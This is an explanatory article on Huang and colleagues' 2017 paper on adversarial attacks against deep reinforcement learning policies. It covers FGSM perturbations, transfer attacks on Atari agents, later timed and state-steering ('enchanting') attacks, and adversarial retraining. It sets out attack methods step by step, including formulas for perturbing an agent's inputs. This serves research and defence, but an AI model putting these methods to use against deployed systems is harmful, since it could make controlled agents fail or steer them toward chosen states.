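# "Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies" (Huang, Papernot, Goodfellow, Duan and Abbeel, 2017)

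## How the attack works and what was known in early 2017

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network acts in an environment, such as a video game, and a training algorithm adjusts it so that it collects more reward. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues showed that tiny, calculated changes to the input of such a network can make it play much worse, in many cases halving its score. The five authors worked at the University of California, Berkeley, Pennsylvania State University and OpenAI. They posted the paper on 8 February 2017, and it appeared in the workshop track of that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Researchers had already used the attack on image classifiers for more than two years, but it was an open question whether it would work on a network that chooses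 actions.

The paper's first illustration comes from Pong, the Atari game in which each player slides a paddle up and down to return a ball. When the trained agent sees the original frame, it picks a move that would meet the ball. When the attacker adds a pattern that changes no pixel by more than a fixed, very small amount, the agent misses the ball and loses the point. According to *Adversarial attack and defense in reinforcement learning*, a later article that reproduces the figure, the agent should have moved down but stood still. The pattern is so faint that saving the altered frame as an ordinary 8-bit image would erase it.

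A second version lets the attacker change a few pixels by a lot. Here the calculation produces a fake ball below the real one, and the paddle goes down when it should go up. The attacker's formula has no term for balls or paddles, and the fake ball appears because the network's output is sensitive to changes in those pixels.

### Policies and the three ways of training them

A policy is the rule that turns what an agent observes into an action, or into probabilities over actions. In this paper, the policy is a neural network that takes as input the last four frames of the game, converted to greyscale, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and rescaled so that brightness runs from 0 to 1. The attacker alters only this input, not the game's state or scoring. The attacker wants to lower the return, the total reward that the agent collects in one episode, which here is the game score.

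Huang and colleagues attacked agents trained with three algorithms. One was the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learns a Q-value for each available action. The Q-value is the reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays optimally afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. A DQN agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the same input always produces the same move. It trains on random samples of its stored past play, so that consecutive, nearly identical frames do not dominate the training.

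Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) train a network that outputs action probabilities directly, and the agent samples its actions from them. TRPO collects long stretches of play with the current policy, then updates the network while limiting how much the policy can change. A3C runs many copies of the game in parallel and updates after every few steps, using a second output that estimates future reward. The attack needs a small change to work on DQN, because a DQN agent outputs a single choice instead of action probabilities.

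### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. These are images that a network misclassifies after changes too small for a person to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that the cause was the linear behavior of deep networks, not their extreme nonlinearity, as early explanations had held. The attack on policies is based on this argument.

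Take a purely linear model that scores an image $x$ by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up, $w^\top x$. An attacker who adds a perturbation $\eta$ changes the score by $w^\top \eta$. If no pixel may move by more than $\epsilon$, the best the attacker can do is to move every pixel by exactly $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w).$$

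With $n$ pixels and an average absolute weight of $m$, the score then shifts by $\epsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of pixels while the change to each pixel stays just as small, so in a large image an attacker can change the score a lot with changes nobody can see.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easy to train. Over a short distance, then, a straight-line approximation should serve. The attacker replaces $w$ with the gradient of the network's loss $J$ with respect to the input, meaning the list of rates at which the loss would rise if each pixel grew a little brighter:

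$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the label. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It is fast because a single backward pass computes the gradient. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, it made a maxout network misclassify 89.4% of images of handwritten digits, and the network's average confidence in those errors was 97.6%.

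The same paper offered a standard for how small a change should be harmless. An 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of 1/255, about 0.004, and discards anything finer, so a classifier should not react to differences smaller than that. The Pong agent does react to them, but an attacker has to add such a small perturbation after the image is converted to decimal numbers and before the network reads it, because 8-bit storage would discard it.

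Adversarial examples also transfer between models. An image computed to fool one network often fools another with a different architecture or different training images, so an attacker with no access to the target can train a substitute network and use images that fool it against the target. Goodfellow and colleagues also attributed this to linearity, arguing that networks trained on the same data resemble the same linear classifier and so have weights that point in similar directions. They computed adversarial examples on a maxout network and tested them on a much simpler linear classifier. When both models erred, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. This is strong evidence for a shared linear component, although a deliberately nonlinear model agreed with the maxout network only 54.3% of the time.

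Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow then tested transfer across a wider range of techniques in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), including neural networks, decision trees and support vector machines. All the techniques were vulnerable to examples computed on another model of the same type. Transfer between types varied more, and deep networks were comparatively resistant to it.

### Why nobody could be sure it would work on policies

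A classifier learns from a fixed set of images, whereas a reinforcement learning agent gathers its own training data as it acts. Its moves determine which situations it learns from, and what it learns changes its later moves. The random numbers that initialise the network also influence what the agent sees. Huang and colleagues reasoned that two policies for the same game could therefore rely on quite different features of the screen. If so, an attack computed on one might have no effect on the other. Some training algorithms might also happen to produce policies that are harder to attack.

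The linear explanation of transfer strengthens the worry, because it relied on a shared training set, which two Pong agents do not have. However, they play the same game, and any competent Pong player has to track the ball, so there was also reason to expect transfer.

The paper tests two kinds of attacker. The better informed one knows the network's architecture, the training algorithm and its settings, and lacks only the random initialisation. The less informed one does not know the algorithm or its settings either. Both can use the game itself for training, so "black box" here refers only to the target's network.

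### From a classifier's loss to a policy's

FGSM needs a loss to increase. For a photograph of a panda the loss compares the network's output with the correct label, but no one labels the frames of a Pong game with correct moves. Huang and colleagues let the policy supply the label. They treat its most heavily weighted action, $a^*$, as the right one, and define $J$ as the cross-entropy between the policy's output and a distribution that puts all its weight on $a^*$. Since every other action has zero weight in that distribution, the cross-entropy reduces to

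$$J = -\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives its favourite action. Raising $J$ means making the agent less inclined to do what it was about to do.

This assumes that the policy plays well. Pushing a strong policy off its preferred action will usually hurt it, but a poor policy might even benefit. The loss also doesn't measure how bad the replacement action is, a limitation that later researchers addressed with stronger attacks.

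A little calculus shows what the gradient does. Suppose the network computes a raw score $z_b$ for each action $b$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the usual softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Then

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_b \pi_\theta(b \mid x)\,\nabla_x (z_b - z_{a^*}).$$

For each action other than the policy's highest-scoring one, the attacker finds the change to the image that would raise that action's score relative to the top one. The attacker then averages these changes, giving more weight to actions with higher probability under the policy.

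FGSM doesn't work directly on DQN, because the agent outputs a single action and a slight change to the image almost never alters it. The gradient of the loss is therefore zero for nearly every input, and FGSM can't use it to choose how to change the image. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a post by the same five authors and Jack Clark, illustrates the problem with the example of a classifier that outputs only "airplane", without its 99.9% confidence. Hiding the confidence removes information the attacker could use, but any image that fooled the classifier before will still fool it.

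The solution is to use the Q-values, which do vary smoothly with the image. Huang and colleagues pass them through a softmax with a temperature of 1 (which leaves the Q-values unscaled) and compute the loss from the resulting probabilities. Only the attacker uses this softmax, while the agent still takes the action with the highest Q-value. With two actions, the temperature would have no effect, because FGSM uses only the gradient's direction, not its length. With more actions, the temperature determines how much more influence the actions with Q-values closest to the highest have on the gradient than the other alternatives.

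### Three ways to limit the attacker

"Small" can mean a slight change everywhere or a large change in a few places, and the paper compares three definitions. Write $d$ for the number of values in the input. The original FGSM uses the max-norm, which caps the change to each value:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J), \qquad \lVert \eta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The $\ell_2$ version caps the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. The attacker moves straight along the gradient, so sensitive pixels change more than insensitive ones:

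$$\eta = \epsilon\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\nabla_x J}{\lVert \nabla_x J \rVert_2}, \qquad \lVert \eta \rVert_2 \le \epsilon\sqrt{d}.$$

The $\ell_1$ version caps the sum of all the absolute changes at $\epsilon d$. The attacker ranks the inputs by how strongly each affects the loss, $\lvert \nabla_x J \rvert_i$, then pushes the top one all the way to 0 or 1, whichever raises the loss, and continues down the list until the budget runs out. (The paper prints the ranking with $\nabla_\theta$, the gradient with respect to the network's weights. This must be a slip, because the ranking runs over inputs.)

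The factors $\sqrt{d}$ and $d$ put the three limits on the same scale, because a perturbation that changes every input value by exactly $\epsilon$ has an $\ell_2$ norm of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ and an $\ell_1$ norm of $\epsilon d$. Four frames of 84 by 84 pixels give $d = 28{,}224$. At $\epsilon = 0.001$, the budgets are:

| Limit | Budget | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Max-norm | 0.001 per input | Every input may move by a thousandth of the brightness range |
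| $\ell_2$ | 0.168 in total length | Larger changes where the network is sensitive, smaller ones elsewhere |
| $\ell_1$ | 28.2 in total change | About 28 inputs may cross the full range from black to white |

At the same $\epsilon$, the $\ell_1$ attacker is the most powerful of the three. Any perturbation that satisfies the max-norm limit also satisfies the $\ell_2$ limit, and any that satisfies the $\ell_2$ limit also satisfies the $\ell_1$ limit. The $\ell_1$ attacker can therefore choose from everything available to the other two, and more. But its changes are less stealthy, since anyone can see 28 values flipped from black to white.

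An invented example with two actions shows how a thousandth of the brightness range can decide a move. Suppose that the score for "up" exceeds the score for "down" by 0.1, that this gap is a linear function of the input, and that the average absolute weight per input is 0.005. The max-norm attack moves each of the 28,224 inputs by 0.001 in the unfavourable direction, so the gap shrinks by

$$0.001 \times 0.005 \times 28{,}224 = 0.141.$$

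The gap falls from 0.1 to −0.041, so the agent goes down. Random noise of the same size would have almost no effect, because the changes to the inputs would mostly cancel out. If each input were equally likely to move up or down by 0.001, and all the weights had the same magnitude, the gap would typically change by about 0.0008.

Concentrating the budget helps the attacker when the weights are uneven. Suppose a few dozen inputs have weights of 0.05, ten times the average, and enough room to change. The $\ell_1$ attacker can apply all 28.2 units to those inputs and move the gap by as much as 1.4. A real policy network is not linear, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

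### Behzadan and Munir, and the question of who was first

In January 2017, a few weeks before the Berkeley and OpenAI paper, Behzadan and Munir of the University of Nevada, Reno, applied adversarial examples to reinforcement learning in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*. They trained a DQN on their own version of Pong and ran three experiments.

For the first, they copied the network at intervals during training, drew 100 random observations from its memory of past play, and tried to make the network prefer a randomly chosen wrong action. They used FGSM and a slower technique, the Jacobian saliency map algorithm, which calculates how each input affects each output and alters the most influential inputs. The saliency method succeeded every time. With a fixed limit on the change, FGSM's success rate fell by about one percentage point for every 100,000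 further training observations.

The second experiment tested transfer. Behzadan and Munir trained another network of similar design and found that more than 70% of the perturbations from either method also affected it. But they trained it on the same stored experience as the first. Transfer between policies was doubtful because each agent collects its own data, so the result is only weak evidence that perturbations transfer between agents that learned separately.

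They mainly studied an attack on an agent that is still learning. The attacker first trains a DQN to lose at Pong by rewarding it with the negative of the score. Because the attacker cannot see the target's weights, it also trains a second network, the replica, on the target's observations to use as a substitute. At each step, the attacker uses the losing policy to select an action, computes a perturbation that makes the replica choose that action, and shows the altered frame to the target. The target's reward soon fell below that of an undisturbed learner, and it kept losing for the rest of the experiment.

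Huang and colleagues cite Behzadan and Munir's work as a study of interference with training, and claim to be the first to use adversarial examples against an agent at test time, after learning is over. Their summary omits Behzadan and Munir's test on 100 observations, which changed a network's choices without retraining it. That test counted altered choices on isolated frames, but did not measure a trained agent's score while it played a game under attack. The claim to be first therefore holds for disrupting a trained agent during play and measuring the lost return, but not for the more general discovery that reinforcement learning networks have adversarial examples.

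Kos and Song submitted a third early paper, *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), to the same ICLR workshop. They described it as "among the first" on the subject and called the work of Huang and colleagues concurrent and independent. The OpenAI post of 24 February 2017 introduced the topic by naming the Berkeley and Nevada papers together, without ranking them.

Later papers divide the credit differently. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (December 2017), Behzadan and Munir credit their own earlier paper with attacks both at test time and during training, and list Huang and colleagues' paper among its extensions. "Extension" is a stretch, because Huang and colleagues' paper followed within weeks and took its method from the literature on image classifiers. A survey by Schott, Delas and colleagues, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning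 Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), also credits Behzadan and Munir with first demonstrating that DQNs are vulnerable, and describes Huang and colleagues' work as later support for the finding. In *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software benchmark for such attacks, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön write instead that Huang and colleagues "first systematically demonstrated" the vulnerability. That is fair if the emphasis is on "systematically", since Huang and colleagues tested three algorithms on four games, whereas Behzadan and Munir had tested one algorithm on one game.

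## What the experiments on four Atari games found

Huang and colleagues attacked agents that play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each game they trained five networks with DQN, five with TRPO and five with A3C, each from a different random initialisation, for sixty networks in total. They kept only networks that came within 80% of the best score over the last ten training iterations, and at most three for each combination of game and algorithm. The attack needs agents that perform well because it treats the action the agent ranks highest as the correct one.

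All the networks have the same layers. The first applies 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels to the image, the second applies 32 filters of 4 by 4 to the result, and a third layer of 256 units feeds the outputs, one for each action. Each network has about 680,000 weights, which was small even for 2017. The agent chooses an action every four frames, and the game repeats it in between.

The TRPO and A3C networks each trained for 200 million steps, TRPO in 2,000 iterations of 100,000 steps and A3C in 200 iterations of a million. Each took a day and a half to two days. DQN trained for two days on a different type of machine, and the paper doesn't give its total number of steps.

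In each test, the attacker altered every input the agent received. Huang and colleagues averaged the return over ten episodes and repeated the test for perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.008 under each of the three limits.

### Scores under white-box attack

With full access to the network, the attacker could substantially lower the agent's return in every game and for every training algorithm. A max-norm attack at $\epsilon = 0.001$ cut the return by half or more in many cases. At equal $\epsilon$, the $\ell_1$ attack did the most damage, as expected given that it permits a larger set of changes. DQN agents were the most vulnerable, especially to max-norm attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

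Halving a score means different things in different games. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, and the return is the difference between the two sides' points, so it runs from −21 to 21. An agent whose return drops from 20 to 10 still wins by 10 points. In Space Invaders, the score can't go below zero and even random firing earns points, so an agent at half its usual score may be closer to random play than the 50% drop suggests.

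Huang and colleagues present their scores as curves, without a table, and they report no control with random noise in the text. Without that control, a reader can't tell how much of the damage comes from the calculated perturbation and how much from disturbing the image at all. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), a paper about stronger attacks, provides both a table and a random-noise control. It re-runs an attack with the same objective, making the agent's favourite action less likely, against agents trained with DQN and with A2C, a synchronous version of A3C. The averages below are over 1,000 episodes, and the values of $\epsilon$ presumably refer to the usual brightness scale from 0 to 1.

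| Game and agent | $\epsilon$ | No attack | Random noise | Calculated attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 |
| Pong, A2C | 0.0005 | 20 | 20 | −4 |
| Seaquest, DQN | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 3,820 |
| Seaquest, A2C | 0.005 | 1,752 | 1,752 | 356 |
| Alien, DQN | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 1,650 | 819 |
| Alien, A2C | 0.001 | 1,615 | 1,629 | 1,062 |

In Pong, random noise did not lower the DQN agent's score, but a calculated perturbation of the same size turned a perfect score into a clear defeat. That size was a fifth of the one Huang and colleagues highlight. Noise visibly lowered the score only for the DQN agent in Seaquest, and the calculated attack lowered that score by almost three times as much.

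It makes sense that the $\ell_1$ attack draws a fake ball in Pong. The pixels that most affect the player's choice lie where a ball would change the best move, and when a few neighbouring pixels there are pushed towards white, the network responds to them as a ball. The real ball covers only a few pixels in the shrunken 84 by 84 frame, so the budget at $\epsilon = 0.001$, which can turn about 28 pixels from black to white across the four frames, should be enough to draw a fake ball in each.

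### A change smaller than one grey level

On the 8-bit scale of grey levels, which runs from 0 to 255, a change of 0.001 is

$$0.001 \times 255 = 0.255$$

of a level, about a quarter. Take a pixel at level 100. The attack moves it to 99.745 or to 100.255, and rounding to the nearest level gives 100 either way. Rounding removes any change below half a level, which is about 0.002.

Huang and colleagues mention this as a sign of how faint the perturbation is, but don't explain what it means for an attacker. Ordinary screens and camera files use 8-bit images, which can't represent a change of a quarter of a grey level, so an attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the running system. Anyone with that much access could probably do more harm in other ways.

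This restriction doesn't apply to the largest perturbation size tested, 0.008, which is about two grey levels, or to the $\ell_1$ attack, which makes large changes that an image file could easily store. But the most striking result, that scores were halved by a change no image file can record, is about the network's numerical input. It gives little support to the paper's closing suggestion that somebody might confuse a self-driving car with paint on the road. Huang and colleagues rely on earlier work with image classifiers for that suggestion.

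Some later researchers chose limits that an 8-bit frame can represent. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes agents trained to withstand changes of one intensity level per pixel, the smallest change such a frame can store. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020), Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues tested changes of one, three and five levels.

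### Attacks computed on a different network

Huang and colleagues tested transfer with two kinds of attacker, neither of which has access to the target's weights. For transfer across policies, the attacker knows the target's training algorithm and its settings but not its random initialisation, and the substitute is another well-performing network trained with the same algorithm. For transfer across algorithms, the attacker doesn't know the algorithm or its settings either, and the substitute was trained with one of the other two algorithms. Both experiments covered every available pairing of substitute and target.

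Attacks did less damage when the attacker knew less. White-box attacks lowered the score most, followed by transfer across policies and then transfer across algorithms. Even so, perturbations computed on an agent trained with a different algorithm significantly reduced the score in most games, particularly at larger $\epsilon$. It had been unclear whether agents that gather their own experience would share weaknesses, and these results showed that to a large extent they do.

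The $\ell_1$ attacks transferred best. For most pairings of game and algorithm, an $\ell_1$ perturbation computed on a different algorithm's network did almost as much harm as one computed on the target itself. The paper doesn't explain why. The fake ball in Pong may transfer well because every competent player has to react to a ball, whichever algorithm trained it, whereas the effect of a faint pattern over the whole screen depends more on the exact weights. The strength of the $\ell_1$ attack at a given $\epsilon$ could also explain the result. If the white-box version already pushes the score close to its minimum, a somewhat weaker transferred attack would produce nearly the same score.

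The less informed attacker had more help than the description implies. Huang and colleagues used one architecture throughout, so the substitute always had the same hidden layers as the target, and it received frames prepared in the same way. The experiments therefore don't show what happens when the attacker guesses the architecture wrong. Transfer removes only the need to see the target's weights. The attacker must still read each input and replace it before the agent reads it.

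### How far the evidence reaches

The central result is secure even with only ten episodes, because the drops in score are large compared with the ordinary variation between episodes. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, for example, the unattacked DQN agent for Seaquest had a mean score of 10,650 with a standard deviation of 2,716. An average over ten such episodes has a standard error of about 860, or 8% of the mean. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain a score that falls by half, but it could explain a gap of ten percentage points between two curves.

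Variation between networks is harder to judge, because no combination of game and algorithm has more than three networks. Seaquest with A3C has only one, which means the other four training runs all ended below 80% of the best score. There is no second A3C network to serve as a substitute, so transfer across policies can't be tested there.

Using FGSM makes the measured damage an underestimate. Huang and colleagues chose the method because it is quick to compute, and accepted that a slower one might succeed more often. But they also gave the attacker advantages. The attacker perturbs every input, so the results don't show how many altered frames it takes to lose a game. And because the gradient covers the whole input, the attacker can change all four stacked frames at each decision, including three that the agent has already seen. Someone who tampered with a camera could alter only the newest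 frame and couldn't change it again later. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that single-frame attacks fit the setting better in concept, although its own experiments also use the four-frame version, for efficiency.

Huang and colleagues tried no defence. They suggested two for future work, training on perturbed inputs and detecting them during play.

### Whether DQN is really the weakest

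In most later comparisons, agents trained with DQN also did worse under attack than agents trained with A3C or related algorithms, but it's much less clear that the training algorithm is the reason.

A strength of the 2017 experiment here was that all three algorithms trained the same architecture. But the agents differed in how much training they had, what scores they reached, and how they turned the network's output into actions. A DQN agent always takes the top-ranked action, so its move changes whenever an attack pushes another action above it. An agent that samples its moves reacts more gradually. If an attack shifts the probabilities of "up" and "down" from 60% and 40% to 40% and 60%, the agent still goes up 40% of the time.

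*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) compared DQN and A3C on five games, three of which Huang and colleagues also used, with a slower and more precise attack than FGSM. DQN was more vulnerable in most of the games. Pong was the exception, although it is one of the games where Huang and colleagues found DQN especially weak. Lin and colleagues took each algorithm's network from its original paper, so the two agents differed in architecture as well as algorithm.

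Huang and colleagues guessed that stronger agents may be more robust, since A3C generally outperforms DQN on Atari games. They based this on A3C's reputation and a similar finding for image classifiers, but later measurements count against it. Oikarinen and colleagues compared A3C agents they had trained with DQN agents from an earlier paper, all undefended. Their attack repeats the gradient step ten times and can change each pixel by at most one grey level. In BankHeist, DQN fell from 1,326 points to 30, while A3C fell from 1,109 to 1,103. In RoadRunner, DQN fell from 43,390 to zero and A3C from 34,420 to 31,040. DQN was the stronger player in both games before the attack, but it was less robust. In Pong, both agents scored a perfect 21 before the attack, and afterwards DQN scored −21 while A3C still scored 21.

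The Alien results in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* support the same conclusion. The DQN and A2C agents were almost equally good without an attack, but under attack DQN lost half its score and A2C about a third, even though A2C's attacker had the larger budget. So playing strength can't be the main explanation for the difference, at least for these agents.

Oikarinen and colleagues proposed two other reasons for their A3C result. Their A3C network had max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small patch and so tend to filter out slight changes. A3C agents also act more randomly while they learn, so they practice recovering from odd moves. During the tests, the A3C agent always took its most probable action, so sampling during play can't explain their result.

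The pooling layers may matter a great deal. In Pong, this A3C agent kept its perfect score even at three grey levels, or 0.012. The A2C agent in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* went from 20 to −4 at 0.0005, less than a twentieth of that. A2C and A3C are nearly the same algorithm, so something else about the two agents, or about the two attacks, must account for most of the difference. The ten-step attack may also have failed to find perturbations that exist. Oikarinen and colleagues also calculated a pessimistic score by assuming that the agent takes the worst action they could not mathematically rule out. At one grey level, the A3C agent got −21 in Pong by this measure, the same as DQN. This means that nobody has shown the agent to be safe. It doesn't prove that a successful attack exists, because such calculations are often far too pessimistic for networks trained without a defence.

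Behzadan and Hsu (2019) separately tested practice in recovering from odd moves in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*. They used CartPole, a simple task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. They assumed an attacker that can force any action, and trained it to do the most harm with the fewest interventions. The test therefore measures the harm from wrong actions, not how small a change flips an action. With at most five forced actions per episode, the attacker lowered the score, out of a possible 500 points, by about 463 for a DQN agent, 268 for an agent trained with PPO (a simpler successor to TRPO) and 224 for an A2C agent. DQN again did worst, but it had trained for 100,000 steps, against 500,000 for A2C and a million for PPO.

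## Reception, stronger attacks and doubts about the attacker, 2017 to 2019

Huang and her co-authors presented the attack as safety research. In the OpenAI post of 24 February 2017, they and Jack Clark called adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety" that researchers could work on in the short term. The hard question in AI safety was how to ensure that learning agents far more intelligent than people would behave as their designers intend. A Pong player that misses the ball because of an invisible pattern is a present-day, easy-to-study case of a trained system doing something its designers did not intend. The post also pointed readers to cleverhans, a free library by Goodfellow and Papernot that people could use to attack their own models.

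Huang and Goodfellow discussed the work in March 2018 on the TWIML podcast episode *Adversarial Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Agents with Sandy Huang & Ian Goodfellow*. According to the episode description, changing a single pixel value can throw off an Atari agent. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* (2020) reported that "a single rogue pixel" reliably made the Pong agent lose. The 2017 paper makes a weaker claim, because its $\ell_1$ attack changes a few pixels rather than one.

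Other researchers soon confirmed that neural network policies are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. They disputed when to attack, which action the attack should make the policy take, and whether anyone could carry it out.

### Choosing the moment

In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song attacked an A3C agent that played Pong from frames of 42 by 42 pixels. They used FGSM with the same loss as Huang and colleagues, and added a comparison with random noise, which Huang and colleagues had not made. Their noise raised each pixel by a random amount between 0 and a limit $\beta$. The agent played almost normally up to $\beta = 0.02$ and badly from 0.05. FGSM impaired its play at 0.001, so noise needed a limit 20 to 50 times as large. This noise only brightens pixels, so some of its effect at high limits may come from a brighter screen overall.

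They then tried computing perturbations less often, with $\epsilon$ fixed at 0.001. Perturbing only every tenth frame did little harm. Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it in between did as much harm as computing one for every frame. A perturbation therefore keeps working for several frames, so the attacker needs only a tenth of the computation.

The third schedule used the agent's value function, which estimates future reward. The attacker perturbed a frame only when this estimate exceeded 1.4, reasoning that the agent was then close to scoring. This attack perturbed about 120 frames per episode and did far more damage than the attack on every tenth frame, which perturbed about 125.

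Lin and colleagues called the attack on every frame "preliminary". It ignores the fact that successive observations are related, and constant interference is easier to notice. They timed their own attack by how strongly the agent prefers its best action to its worst:

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s).$$

The attacker perturbs the frame only when $c(s)$ reaches a chosen threshold. If the ball in Pong is far away and the agent gives "up", "stay" and "down" probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, $c$ is 0.03 and the attacker waits. When the ball is about to arrive and the probabilities are 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, $c$ is 0.96 and the attacker perturbs the frame. For DQN, Lin and colleagues turned the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, as Huang and colleagues had done.

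At the chosen moments, they used a slower optimisation method by Carlini and Wagner to make the agent take its least preferred action. Across five Atari games, attacking an average of 25% of the time steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them.

The preference gap seems a better guide to when to attack than the value function. A high value means that points are likely, but the next move may not matter. After a winning shot in Pong, for example, the value is high but nothing the agent does in the next few frames can change the outcome. The preference gap measures how strongly the agent prefers some actions to others, so it is more closely tied to whether the choice matters. However, neither paper compares the two rules. Neither tests a detector either, so the claim that rarer attacks are harder to notice is plausible but unmeasured.

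### Steering an agent to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues also built an "enchanting attack", which tries to bring the agent to a particular state some number of steps later rather than just lower its score. They gave the example of making a self-driving car hit a certain obstacle.

The attacker first trains a video-prediction network, which forecasts the screen that a series of actions would produce. The attacker then samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted final screens are closest to the target, draws new sequences that resemble those, and repeats, using the best sequence as the plan. It perturbs the current frame to make the agent take the first action in the plan. After each step, the attacker observes the real result and plans again from there, because the agent sometimes takes a different action.

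To pick targets, Lin and colleagues let the agent play for a while, saved the game, took random actions and recorded the resulting state. Then they restored the saved game and tried to lure the agent to that state. For targets fewer than 40 steps away, they succeeded more than 70% of the time in Ms. Pacman, Pong and Qbert. They did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the video predictions were less accurate.

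An attack counted as successful if the agent ended within a fixed distance of the target screen. The paper doesn't report how often an undisturbed agent would have ended that close anyway, which matters most for targets a few steps away. The targets were arbitrary states rather than disasters. Even so, this was a different kind of threat from an attack that only lowers the score, because the attacker used a series of small errors to carry out a plan.

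### Which action to aim for

Huang and colleagues used a loss that makes the agent less likely to choose the action it rates highest, but does not specify which action it should take instead. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) objected in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* that making the best action less likely does not necessarily make the worst one more likely.

In an invented game, a missile is falling towards the agent's ship. Dodging left is worth 10 points, dodging right 9, and staying put 0. The last two columns show two possible attacks that both cut the probability of dodging left from 0.50 to 0.30.

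| Action | Points | No attack | Best action pushed down | Worst action pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Right | 9 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Stay | 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Average points | | 9.05 | 8.94 | 5.25 |

Making the best action less likely barely hurts the agent, because it dodges right instead. The original loss tends to produce this outcome because its gradient weights each alternative by its current probability, so dodging right gets nine times the weight of staying put.

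Pattanaik and colleagues proposed that the attacker should instead minimise

$$J_w = -\log \pi(a_w \mid x),$$

where $a_w$ is the action with the lowest Q-value. Lowering this loss directly raises the probability of the worst action.

They compared the attacks on Cart-pole and on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The agents used double DQN, a variant of DQN that corrects its tendency to overestimate Q-values. The new gradient attack lowered the reward more than Huang and colleagues' attack did, though they reported this only as curves, without a table.

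But the new loss can't explain the advantage in Cart-pole. The agent can only push the cart left or right, so making one action less likely makes the other more likely, and the gradients of the two losses point in the same direction. The most likely explanation is that Pattanaik and colleagues' attacker tries many step sizes along the gradient and keeps the one that leads to the action with the lowest Q-value. They also tested an attack that draws random noise repeatedly and keeps the most harmful sample, judged the same way. Even this attack, which uses no gradient, beat Huang and colleagues' method. Random search has a good chance of working in these tasks because an observation is only two or four numbers rather than thousands of pixels.

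On Atari games the ranking mostly reversed. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* tests both objectives on seven DQN agents with very small perturbations, and the original one did more damage in six of the games. In Boxing, where the agent normally scored 96, it scored 53 when the attacker pushed down the best action and 88 when the attacker aimed for the worst. RoadRunner was the exception, with scores of 17,012 and 5,765 respectively. A tiny perturbation can probably often make the agent take its second choice but not its last, so an attacker who aims for the last may change nothing. The objection is right about what the loss measures, but aiming for the worst action helps only when the perturbation budget is large enough to reach it.

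### Retraining under attack

Kos and Song also tried to defend their trained Pong agent by training it further with either random noise or FGSM perturbations added to every frame. Once it played well again, they stopped training and attacked it. An agent retrained on strong enough FGSM perturbations resisted FGSM attacks, including those with larger or smaller perturbations than it had trained on. Retraining on noise helped too, though perhaps less. Kos and Song called these results preliminary and warned that slower, optimisation-based attacks might still succeed.

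Their own maps of the agent's choices around a single frame give a reason for caution. One axis followed the FGSM perturbation and the other a random perpendicular direction. At each point they sampled the policy seven times and coloured the point by the most common action. The map was fragmented, with small steps changing the action, and it looked even more fragmented after retraining. Merging Pong's six actions into the three that have different effects didn't smooth it out. Some of the fragmentation may be chance, since when a policy gives actions nearly equal probability, the most common action in seven samples will often differ between neighbouring points.

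If the fragmentation is real, the retrained agent may resist FGSM without being more robust. FGSM follows the slope of the loss at one point, and on a jagged surface that slope is a poor guide to which perturbations cause mistakes. The OpenAI post calls this problem gradient masking, and its example of a classifier that hides its confidence is the simplest case. According to the post, classifiers trained on adversarial examples often withstood a direct attack but failed against perturbations computed on another model. Kos and Song don't report that test, so their agent might have become more robust or only harder to attack with FGSM.

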